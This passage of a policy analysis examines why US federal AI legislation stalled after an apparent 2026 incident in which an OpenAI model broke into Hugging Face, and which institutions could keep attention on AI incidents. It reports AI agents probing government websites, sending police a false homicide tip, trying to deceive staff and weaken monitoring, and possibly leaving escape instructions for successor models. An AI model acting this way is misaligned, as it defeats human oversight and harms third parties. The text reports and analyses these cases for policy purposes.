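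The resignation probably did add urgency, though. The Straits Times found that it drew a broader reaction than earlier warnings from inside the companies had, and that this reaction put pressure on Thune and Klobuchar. By then the breach was more than seven weeks old, so with a 7-day half-life, less than 1% of the original spike in attention would have remained. Coxon's letter acted as a second shock, although it revealed no new accident and harmed nobody. It may have drawn this reaction partly because the summer's incidents had made his warning easier to believe.

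OpenAI tried to use the moment to push for federal legislation. On 9 September its chief global affairs officer published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), an essay asking Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. Lehane used "window" slightly differently from Kingdon. He worried that AI capabilities would outgrow the institutions that govern them, whereas Kingdon's windows close because politicians lose interest or opportunity. Lehane had an interest in the outcome, since his company had caused the breach and wanted one federal framework. But he asked for binding rules on companies like his own, which is harder to dismiss as public relations than a call for more voluntary pledges.

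On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported disagreement over how far the bill should go.

According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (a "duty of care") and send government auditors to test its products. If the government wanted to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, federal courts would have a role, and the company could challenge the decision there. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". If the senators had not settled that either,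 they were still some way from a finished bill.

By 16 September, six days after the report that a bill was gaining momentum, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window before the midterm elections as "essentially shut". On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that both Cruz and Klobuchar had confirmed that no committee would act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties still had no agreed bill, and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

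The Senate talks reached a standstill in one of the most alarming weeks the AI industry had ever had, so fading attention does not explain why the policy window closed. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident the day after Coxon resigned. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, and Altman agreed the same day. AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September. For the rest of the month, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's admission that its agents had probed American and Australian government websites, its pause in training, and its decision on 28 September not to release its newest model.

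### What blocked a law

The congressional calendar made a new law much less likely. The August recess took up much of the period when the incident was news, and the election campaign took up the rest. The House had only the week of 14 September to act before a break that lasted until after the elections, according to WLRN. To pass in time, a bill that senators introduced that week would have needed committee votes, a Senate vote, a House vote and agreement between the chambers within five days. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said on 13 September that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

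But Congress did pass a big bill in the lame duck, an overhaul of federal permits for energy projects and other infrastructure. The Senate voted to end debate on 9 November, six days after the election, and passed the bill on 19 November by 62 votes to 33. The House passed the Senate's text on 1 December by 249 votes to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). The bill ran to nearly 500 pages and amended several landmark environmental laws. Unlike the AI bill, it had an agreed text and the president's promise to sign it. The calendar explains why senators missed their chance in September, but not why they had no AI bill ready for November.

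Part of the answer is probably preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors promised to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The Senate proposal would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Supporters of strict regulation worry that a weak federal law would replace stronger state laws, including California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

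The dispute became public in October, when Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to a few congressional offices. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the draft would have required outside evaluators to report imminent risks within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of disaster through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The disaster would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do $1 billion of damage. The draft would also have overridden SB 53.

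Safety advocates criticized the proposal as weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that it could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. The July breach injured nobody, and there is no sign that it cost close to $1 billion, so a court applying the proposal's test might well have refused to block the model behind it. Anthropic then promised to update the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds.

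None of the reports on the Senate talks establishes that they failed because of preemption. Cruz cited only a lack of bipartisan agreement. Trahan provided some indirect evidence after the election, when she began rewriting the FRONTIER Act. One of her changes was to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. This suggests that Democrats had needed to accept broad preemption to win Republican support, and that they no longer felt they had to concede as much.

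The two parties also had different reasons to wait. On 14 September, Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Reuters took this as a hint that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules, and considered such a bill unlikely to pass. On 19 September he blamed Democrats for the rising concern about AI. Weeks before an election, Republican leaders would have had little to gain from making their members vote on a bill their own president had belittled. Thune and Cruz still wanted some kind of bill, and Thune said on 14 September that the United States could have guardrails without losing its lead in AI.

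For Democrats, a likely victory in November made a compromise in September less attractive. No Democrat in the AI talks seems to have said so publicly, but Representative Greg Casar made the same argument about the permitting bill, urging colleagues to use their coming majority to get better terms. Casar had also announced a plan with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban "superintelligence" permanently, so he probably would not have accepted a weak AI bill more readily. Still, 46 House Democrats voted for the permitting bill, which shows that many in the party were willing to compromise. The AI talks may never have produced an offer good enough to show whether they would do the same on AI.

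In September, two groups of senators tried to pass AI bills by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once if no senator objects. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, planned to use the procedure on 16 September for a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. He thought it was the only AI measure Congress could pass in the near term, and he expected a broader bill to be impossible before the election and probably during the lame duck too. Lau and colleagues record that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and Kennedy's was probably one of them. Some Republicans therefore seem to have opposed even a narrow bill from a member of their own majority party that gave the government no control over the switch.

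By late September, legislators and companies had proposed a licensing scheme for auditors, a duty of care, kill switches, guidelines for agents and an outright ban on superintelligence. Kingdon says a policy window can close because no single alternative emerges, and that explanation fits these ten weeks better than a loss of interest does.

### What governments adopted instead

The White House accord of 29 September calls for frontier developers to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of it. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it alongside Trump, who told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed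 accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no fine. However, the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps" once AI has developed further, which may be useful to advocates later. Trump thus signed a document that leaves room for a statute fifteen days after suggesting that he wouldn't sign one.

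Voluntary pledges can close a policy window, but this one can't have stalled the Senate talks, because the report that they had stalled appeared early on the morning of 29 September, hours before the executives had lunch with Trump. The accord may still have made it easier for Republicans not to restart the talks.

Voluntary action also carries legal risk. After Amodei and Altman backed a slowdown, four paying users of AI chatbots filed a proposed class action claiming the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating it. Whatever the merits of that case, a company has a better defence if a statute orders it to slow down than if it agrees to with its rivals.

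The administration kept using powers it already had. In early October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. On 15 October, news broke that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on their security incidents and safeguards. A day later, three government bodies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. Agencies also acted first after earlier crises, but most of these steps are milder than grounding an aircraft or issuing an order to pipeline companies.

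California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September, 51 days after OpenAI's finding. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* and Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* both give this date. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January and creates a voluntary scheme in which the state recognises expert organisations that can assess AI systems. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with Californian law to register with the state from 2029, and bars auditors from checking their own earlier work or companies in which they have an interest.

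Both laws regulate who may audit AI developers, but neither yet requires a developer to have an audit. A company could ignore both laws and keep operating in California. As Mondaq explains, though, a company that volunteers for an audit may be able to reduce its legal liability if its system later does harm, which gives it some reason to take part.

The breach didn't produce these laws, either. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, and SB 813 carries out a recommendation from an expert panel that Newsom had convened. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, did tie the signing to that week's warnings about powerful AI in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. OpenAI's support came too late to matter, since Lehane announced it around the same time that Newsom's office announced the signing. But OpenAI acknowledged that it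 had not endorsed some of these bills before and had changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

Newsom's next move, an executive order on 18 September, looks more like a response to events. It brought forward some deadlines in the two laws by about a year and raised the possibility of placing assessors inside frontier developers and of a kill switch that the government could verify. On 21 September he signed seven bills on the energy and water use of data centres. On 30 September he signed thirteen more AI bills, which Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents mainly as protections for workers. One forbids employers to leave decisions on discipline and dismissal to AI alone.

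The legislative calendar helped in California and hurt in Washington. California's legislature had finished its session by the start of September, and Governor Newsom had until the end of the month to sign or veto the bills it had passed. He therefore had finished bills and a deadline when the news about rogue agents and Coxon's resignation came out. The Senate had a topic and several sponsors at that point, but no bill text.

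### The election and the plans for January

In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an apparent mandate to address AI policy, based on NBC's exit poll. Much of the sentiment in that poll was about data centres, so the mandate for safety rules on frontier developers is weaker than it looks.

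Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act is the most concrete plan. Besides narrowing preemption, it would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte, who sponsored the original, had not signed on to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

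Democrats have not decided who in Congress will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it because they would lose part of their jurisdiction. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint AI committee of both chambers. Schumer hasn't taken a position on a joint committee. Some House members have also formed an AI safety caucus.

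Chip exports then took over much of the debate on technology. Members of both parties pushed to add stricter controls on chip exports to the annual defence bill, with support from both Johnson and Jeffries. So the AI measure with the best prospects in the last weeks of the old Congress was about selling chips to China. It might have passed without the breach, and it would do nothing to stop an AI agent from breaking into a company.

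### The case that the window closed in about ten weeks

If the window opened with OpenAI's finding and closed when the Senate talks stalled, it lasted 71 days. Counting from Hugging Face's disclosure makes it 75, and stopping at the report of 16 September makes it 58. All three figures are close to two months, and they are generous because Congress was away for most of that time and a bill seemed likely to appear soon for only about a week.

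Several things suggest that the opportunity has gone. The FRONTIER Act expires with the old Congress and will have to start again in January. By then the breach will be more than five months old, and little of the original alarm will remain under any plausible half-life. The bipartisan partnership behind the bill is weakening. The president, who must sign any law unless two-thirds of both chambers override him, can cite a voluntary accord. When Congress returned after the election, it took up permits and its members pushed for chip controls, but the Senate negotiators' bill did not reappear.

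This argument relies on the situation at day 71, which is very early to conclude that a law will not pass. At the same point after Sputnik, the *Exxon Valdez* spill and the Colonial Pipeline attack, Congress was still months away from passing the laws that followed. Anyone applying the same standard then would have ruled out three laws that now look like direct responses to a crisis.

### The case that the election reopened it

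An election can open a policy window by itself, as it did for the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. On this view, the breach gave legislators a problem to solve, the drafting done over the summer gave them solutions, and the November election created the political conditions for acting. Public attention would matter less now, because legislators who already want to act don't need pressure from voters.

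New incidents have also kept attention on the subject. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring while working on internal coding tasks. Clayton's assessment is due around the start of February, a few weeks after Democrats take over the committees. Incoming Democratic chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and will be able to issue subpoenas.

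Still, the comparison with 1933 fails in an important way, because voters replaced the president then and haven't this time. The election has changed what can pass the House much more than what can become law. Supporters of a stricter FRONTIER Act can probably pass it in the House, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate. If Trump vetoed it, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, assuming that every Democrat voted for it. Each change Trahan makes to please her own party, such as weaker preemption, makes those Republican votes harder to win.

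It also isn't clear that the breach had much effect on the election result. Voters' top concerns were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran, and Democrats had campaigned against data centres for months before July. If Democrats would have won anyway, the new policy window would have opened in November without the breach. The breach would then have affected only which measures legislators try to pass, such as those on incident reporting.

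So far, the evidence fits the ten-week reading better for a federal framework statute. A policy window requires a real chance of adoption, and a strict bill has no such chance without Trump's signature, even with 259 Democrats in the House. That judgement would change if Trump decided to turn his accord into law, or if leaders attached a modest version of the FRONTIER Act to a spending or defence bill that he couldn't easily veto. Congress could also pass something narrow, such as a duty to report incidents. If it did so by July 2027, the law would have passed within a year of the breach, which is quick by the standards of earlier crises, and most people would probably call it a response to Hugging Face.

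The election most plainly reopened a window in the states. Democrats flipped six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. They also won the attorney general's office in five, including Texas and Ohio. States can pass laws without Trump's signature and can copy California's statutes, and OpenAI has publicly encouraged them to converge on common safeguards. Florida has gone further and is asking a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The main threat to state regulation is a federal law with broad preemption, which is one reason some advocates of regulation may be relieved that the Senate talks stalled.

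## Which institutions could keep attention on an AI incident?

As of early December 2026, no institution in the United States, Britain or the European Union has to investigate a serious AI incident and publish its findings. Congressional committees, the Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission's AI Office can compel companies to hand over evidence, but they can choose not to. The specialist AI institutes in London and Washington depend on companies cooperating voluntarily. If the next incident stays on the agenda longer than the Hugging Face breach did, it will probably be because a few politicians decided to pursue it.

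### How an institution prolongs a window

An institution can bring an incident back into the news, as a second shock would, or keep officials working on the issue after the public has moved on.

Requiring officials to publish a report by a set date helps keep an incident in the news, because journalists can plan their coverage, campaigners can prepare their demands and legislators can schedule a hearing for the following week. Officials who choose their own date can hold back an embarrassing report until few people care.

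Suppose that, in the half-life model, attention has a floor of 5, a threshold of 20 and a half-life of 7 days, and a report raises it from the floor to 55. Attention stays above the threshold until the excess over the floor shrinks from 50 to 15, which takes h·log2(50/15), or about 1.7 half-lives (12 days). To keep attention above the threshold for a year, an inquiry would need an equally striking event about every 12 days, which few could manage. Most can give legislators two or three short periods of high attention on dates known in advance, which help only if somebody has a bill ready by then.

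The power to compel testimony matters because a second shock needs new facts, and companies can otherwise choose which facts to release. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*, 23 members of the House complained to Anthropic in August that it had not released the logs of its models' break-ins. A committee with subpoena power could have demanded them. A legal duty to report incidents also requires companies to disclose facts. It matters most when an incident has no outside victim, because nobody else would disclose it.

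An inquiry's recommendations are useful later, when legislators are trying to agree on a text. If all its members sign one list, as the 9/11 Commission's did, legislators have a common starting point, and reporters can count a year later how many items the government has carried out. Somebody also has to keep that count, answer victims' letters and update the draft bill, which people do more reliably when it is their job.

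### The Kemeny Commission

President Carter set up a commission on the Three Mile Island accident on 11 April 1979, two weeks after it happened. John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, chaired it. The other eleven members included a state governor, a trade union leader and a woman who lived near the plant. Carter's executive order gave the commission six months from its first meeting to report.

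In May, Congress passed a joint resolution giving the commission power to compel witnesses, which an executive order could not do. The commission held public hearings, and its staff took more than 150 sworn depositions. On 30 October, 216 days after the accident, it reported that the equipment had been good enough to keep the accident minor, but that human failures had made it serious. These included poor operator training and a widespread belief among regulators that the plants were already safe enough.

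Carter responded publicly on 7 December. He rejected the best-known recommendation, to replace the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with a single administrator, but he strengthened the chairman's powers the following year and appointed a committee to monitor progress on nuclear safety. The utilities founded an institute in December 1979 to inspect one another's plants. In June 1980 Congress tightened the rules on emergency planning around reactors.

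It is hard to say how much of this the commission caused, because the regulator and Congress ran their own investigations and the utilities had begun planning their institute before the report came out. The commission's clearest contribution was probably its deadline, which meant the president had to take a position on a list of specific changes seven months after the accident, when most of the original alarm would normally have faded.

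The case gives some reason to think a contained AI incident could hold attention, because the accident did little measurable physical harm. But it drove well over 100,000 people from their homes, and no AI incident has yet done that. President Trump has not appointed a similar commission on the July breach. The nearest equivalent is the 120-day assessment that Jay Clayton promised in October. It has a deadline, but Clayton works for the president, and he promised to assess AI in general and did not commit to investigating the breach in public.

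### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States had a standing body that could have reviewed the breach. The Department of Homeland Security launched the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, as President Biden had ordered after the Colonial Pipeline attack. Its members, who were government officials and private-sector security experts, reviewed major cyber incidents and published what they had learned. The order allowed the board to review attacks on private companies, which would have included the one on Hugging Face.

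The board's report on Microsoft shows that such a body can draw attention to an incident long after the first headlines. In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud service. In a report published in April 2024, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. That June, about a year after the intrusion came to light, Microsoft's president told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

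In January 2025, the new Trump administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and never finished. The administration didn't need a vote in Congress to dismiss the board's members, because Congress had never written the board into law. The Biden administration had asked Congress in 2023 to do so and to give the board a limited subpoena power.

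The board had weaknesses even before then. Its members had other full-time jobs, it relied on companies to cooperate, and some members worked for competitors of the companies under review. Still, it was the country's closest thing to an accident investigator for computer systems. Although the Kemeny Commission was temporary, it lasted long enough to report. The board was supposed to be permanent but did not last through a change of president. An AI review board created by presidential order would run the same risk in January 2029, or sooner if it embarrassed the president who appointed it.

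### What companies have to report, and to whom

The table compares the main bodies and laws that might receive news of an AI incident.

| Body or measure | Legal basis | Powers over companies | Deadline for incident reports | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department; no statute of its own | None; companies give access voluntarily | None | Operating |
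| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Part of a Commerce Department agency; no statute of its own | None; voluntary agreements | None | Operating |
| EU AI Office and code of practice | AI Act; the code is a voluntary way to comply with it | Can demand documents and access to models; the Commission can impose fines | "Without undue delay" in the act; 2 to 15 days in the code | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
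| California SB 53 | State law, signed September 2025 | Duty to publish safety frameworks and report incidents; fines up to $1 million per violation | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | State law, signed December 2025 | Similar duties; new oversight office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
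| House Democrats' request | Letter to five companies | None | 48 hours | Voluntary |
| House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Informal group of members | None | None | Launched 19 November |

The shortest legal deadlines for reporting an incident are a matter of days, so officials can learn of it while the public is still alarmed. But the deadlines depend on when the company learns what happened. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* quotes ten House members who pointed out that OpenAI did not know for roughly a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. In July, the 72 hours would have started on about the 20th, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the hack.

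Definitions may matter more than deadlines. SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured;
- a catastrophic risk, such as a disaster that kills more than 50 people, actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
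- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The July breach injured nobody and happened during a test, so OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it owed California no report. The behaviour OpenAI disclosed in October fits the law better, because its agents had tried to deceive staff and weaken monitoring during ordinary coding work. Officials would still have to decide whether that behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely. A contained breach could therefore dominate the news for a week without triggering the strongest reporting law then in force in the United States.

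California keeps the individual reports confidential. From 1 January 2027, its emergency services office must give the governor and legislature a yearly summary that anonymises and aggregates them. The first is due more than five months after the breach. It will give journalists a fixed date for coverage, but perhaps little to report. A sharp rise in the total could make news, although readers would not learn which company was responsible.

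Confidential incident reports could make AI systems safer while doing almost nothing to keep a policy window open. American pilots have reported their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA since the 1970s, and they would probably report fewer if their names were published. Engineers at AI companies may be similarly reluctant to report mistakes publicly. A legislature that wanted both candid reports and public attention could require a short public notice immediately and keep the technical details private.

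In Europe, the code of practice sets reporting deadlines according to the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This is the best existing arrangement for keeping officials working on an incident, because each report gives them a reason to ask more questions.

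Its effect on public attention is weaker. The AI Office must protect confidential information and has no duty to publish each report. Meta refused to sign the code, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the act. It is also unclear how far the act applies to a model that a company is still testing in California and has not released in Europe, and several of the summer's incidents happened during tests.

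More American states may add duties. Illinois's SB 315 is another state measure in this area. National Law Review expects laws in Illinois, California, New York, Colorado and Texas to keep setting the baseline for compliance, because a Democratic Congress is much less likely to override them. Separate reporting dates in several states would give journalists more occasions to return to the subject, but would also divide the evidence among offices that may not be free to share it.

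### Institutes that depend on an invitation

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ people whose job is to understand the most capable models. Both test models by agreement with the developers. After an incident, neither can enter a company without its consent or question its engineers under oath.

Their expertise could still help prolong a window. When a company and its critics disagree about what an AI agent did, a legislator needs someone independent to explain the logs. The British institute is better placed to do this, with more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025. Congress allowed its American counterpart up to $10 million in 2024. But a company that expects an unflattering conclusion can withhold access next time, so both institutes have a reason to be careful about what they publish.

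Governments can also change what the institutes do. In February 2025, British ministers renamed their AI Safety Institute and shifted its focus further towards crime and national security. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the American AI Safety Institute. Neither change required a law. Both bodies kept their staff and much of their testing, so an institute can remain useful under a new government, but it might not pursue an incident that its government wanted to ignore.

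A government can act forcefully on an AI concern and still reveal little about it. According to Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of an undisclosed national security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. The department and the company then negotiated in private for 18 days before the government lifted the restrictions. Officials held no hearing and set no date for an explanation, so the public had no events to follow between the shutdown and the models' return.

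### Databases that count incidents

The AI Incident Database, compiled partly by volunteers, collects reports of harm from AI around the world. So does the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Neither has power over companies, but both could keep attention on a series of incidents by showing that a new one is part of a pattern.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how an informal judgement by people who track incidents became international news without any new crime. The AI Incident Database published a blog post stating that deepfake-enabled fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran an article that called the post a study and reported fraud "on an industrial scale". The researchers see this as a sign of public demand for such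 judgements, and of the responsibility to get them right.

They are less confident about the counts. The database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, but most came from media reports, so it misses minor events and overrepresents famous ones. An increase may mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists have become more interested. Legislators who treated an increase as proof of growing danger would partly be measuring the attention they hoped the database would sustain.

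Delay is another weakness. Abraham and colleagues examined 75 self-driving car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 and found an average delay of 170 days before they were reported. Even if attention had a 30-day half-life, only about 2% of the original spike would remain by then. The average may exaggerate the problem for a major incident, because the press would cover a disaster at once, and a few old cases added years later could raise the average a great deal.

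Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report every collision and the number of miles driven to the state, so officials can calculate a collision rate. The researchers used these reports to check the media-based data and concluded that statistical models based only on media reports were inadequate. No comparable record exists for AI agents, so nobody outside the AI companies knows how many hours of testing there are per escape.

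### Letters, a caucus and a fight over committees

Congress has the strongest tools for holding public attention, but the members most eager to use them have been in the minority. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats led by Rep. Casar asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule immediate hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Casar wanted the executives to answer questions under oath. His group also sent OpenAI 23 questions with a deadline of 24 August. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that one was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. The Democrats could not put the executives under oath themselves. Johnson could have, and in practice so could a Republican committee chairman, although Stanciuc wrote that only Johnson could.

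Some Republicans did take an interest. Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote jointly to OpenAI that they looked forward to working with industry on the security of testing environments. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into the breach. The ten House members quoted by FedScoop, three of them Republicans, wrote that Congress could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting". Johnson cancelled a day of votes that week, and the House left for the election a day early.

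In late October, senior Democrats on the House committees that deal with AI wrote to five frontier developers, asking them to tell Congress about safety incidents, and about cases of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, within 48 hours of detection. Targeted News Service carried the announcement from both Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, and Frank Pallone, her counterpart on energy and commerce. Companies can legally ignore the request, but these Democrats expect to run the committees in January, when they could subpoena a company that didn't answer.

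The prospect already seems to be affecting legal advice. National Law Review tells companies to catalogue their AI incidents, review how they keep documents and prepare executives to testify. Companies that follow this advice will have better records for investigators to request, even without a new law. The AI Kill Switch Act would go further, requiring companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic evidence, including model weights, according to a summary published by Rep. Lieu. This would help any later inquiry, because a company that has retrained or deleted a model can no longer show investigators what the model did.

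The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is the only new body in Congress with a plan for the first days after an incident. According to Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), the caucus will bring together developers, technical experts and officials to brief members after a serious incident, and will identify possible responses. It will also endorse bills, keep congressional offices informed and speak publicly about AI safety. Lau and colleagues write that it would use members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what caused an incident.

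These services are useful, particularly to a member with only one staffer covering all of technology, but they are all voluntary. A House caucus has no budget, no staff of its own and no power to summon anyone, so a company could skip a briefing or send a lawyer instead. The caucus's best asset is its membership. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counted seven Republicans among the 26 founding members, and one of the three co-chairs is a Republican. During a crisis, a group like this could help sponsors find Republican votes, which the September talks in the Senate lacked.

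A special committee on AI could do more to keep attention on an incident. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed one in November, while two candidates were competing to lead Senate Democrats, and told both that the winner should have a "day one plan". Ron Wyden wanted to see the specifics and Bernie Sanders did not immediately endorse the idea, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Wyden and Sanders both expect to chair committees of their own. Ted Cruz said that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense".

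A special committee could keep attention on AI after an incident because it would have no other subject. Responsibility for AI is now split among the commerce, judiciary, homeland security, intelligence and labour committees, and each can hold one hearing and then return to its usual work. A special committee would have to keep working on AI even when there was little news about it. Cruz's objection has some force, though, because existing committees already have draft bills, experienced staff and the authority to send legislation to the floor, while a new one would spend its first months hiring.

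The House committee on the climate crisis, which Democrats set up in 2019, suggests how the dispute might end. Existing committee chairs protected their jurisdiction, and the new committee could neither issue subpoenas nor write bills. It still published a long plan in 2020, and by its own count hundreds of its recommendations became law. Republicans abolished it when they took the House in 2023. A weak AI committee might similarly keep proposals ready until they had a better chance of passing, but it could not force a company to explain an incident.

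Whether hearings are open matters as much as which committee holds them. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held nine private "AI Insight Forums" for senators, and the resulting working group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that the forums left the press and the public with little understanding of the proposals, and that this helped to sink later bills. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Open hearings might not have changed those senators' minds, but private meetings could not renew public attention, and the Senate released no full record of them that people could consult after the July breach.

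Even with subpoenas, Democrats will have to choose what to investigate. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' plans for the Congress that begins on 3 January. As of 1 December, eight of its ten latest entries concerned the chipmaker Nvidia, mostly its sales to China and President Trump's part in the return of its chief executive. None concerned the Hugging Face breach. The list follows the news and could change quickly. Committees follow the news too, so an investigation that depends on their interest is a poor guarantee that anyone will still be investigating an incident six months later.

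### Who could start an inquiry today

A congressional committee could start an investigation this week if its Republican chairman agreed, and a Democratic chair could do so from 3 January. A committee investigation is the most likely route to public testimony about the summer's incidents. Public Citizen, a consumer group, has called for one in an open letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*. The Federal Trade Commission has already issued subpoenas, but it normally investigates in private and need not report publicly by any particular date. President Trump could appoint a commission at any time, as Carter did, but it would need Congress to give it subpoena power, and nothing he has said about AI suggests that he wants one. He could also fill the empty seats on the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could advise any of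 these bodies but could not open a compulsory inquiry itself.

California's attorney general could investigate whether a developer broke SB 53, which is a narrower question than why an incident happened. New York's new office will have no incident duties to enforce until January.

British ministers have the most suitable law, the Inquiries Act 2005. It lets a minister set up an inquiry into events that cause public concern, and the inquiry's chair can compel witnesses and documents. The chair cannot make people outside the United Kingdom give evidence, so an inquiry would get more from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, than from engineers in San Francisco. Inquiries can also be very slow. The government announced the Grenfell inquiry the day after the fire, and the final report came out more than seven years later.

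Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can already demand documents from a company whose model is on the European market, then evaluate the model itself. The public might hear nothing until the Office proposed a fine or closed the case.

Nobody could start a compulsory inquiry on behalf of several countries at once. If an AI agent developed in one country attacked computers in a second and harmed patients in a third, each government would have to investigate its own part. The OECD could record the event in its database.

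## How long would the window be for different kinds of AI incident?

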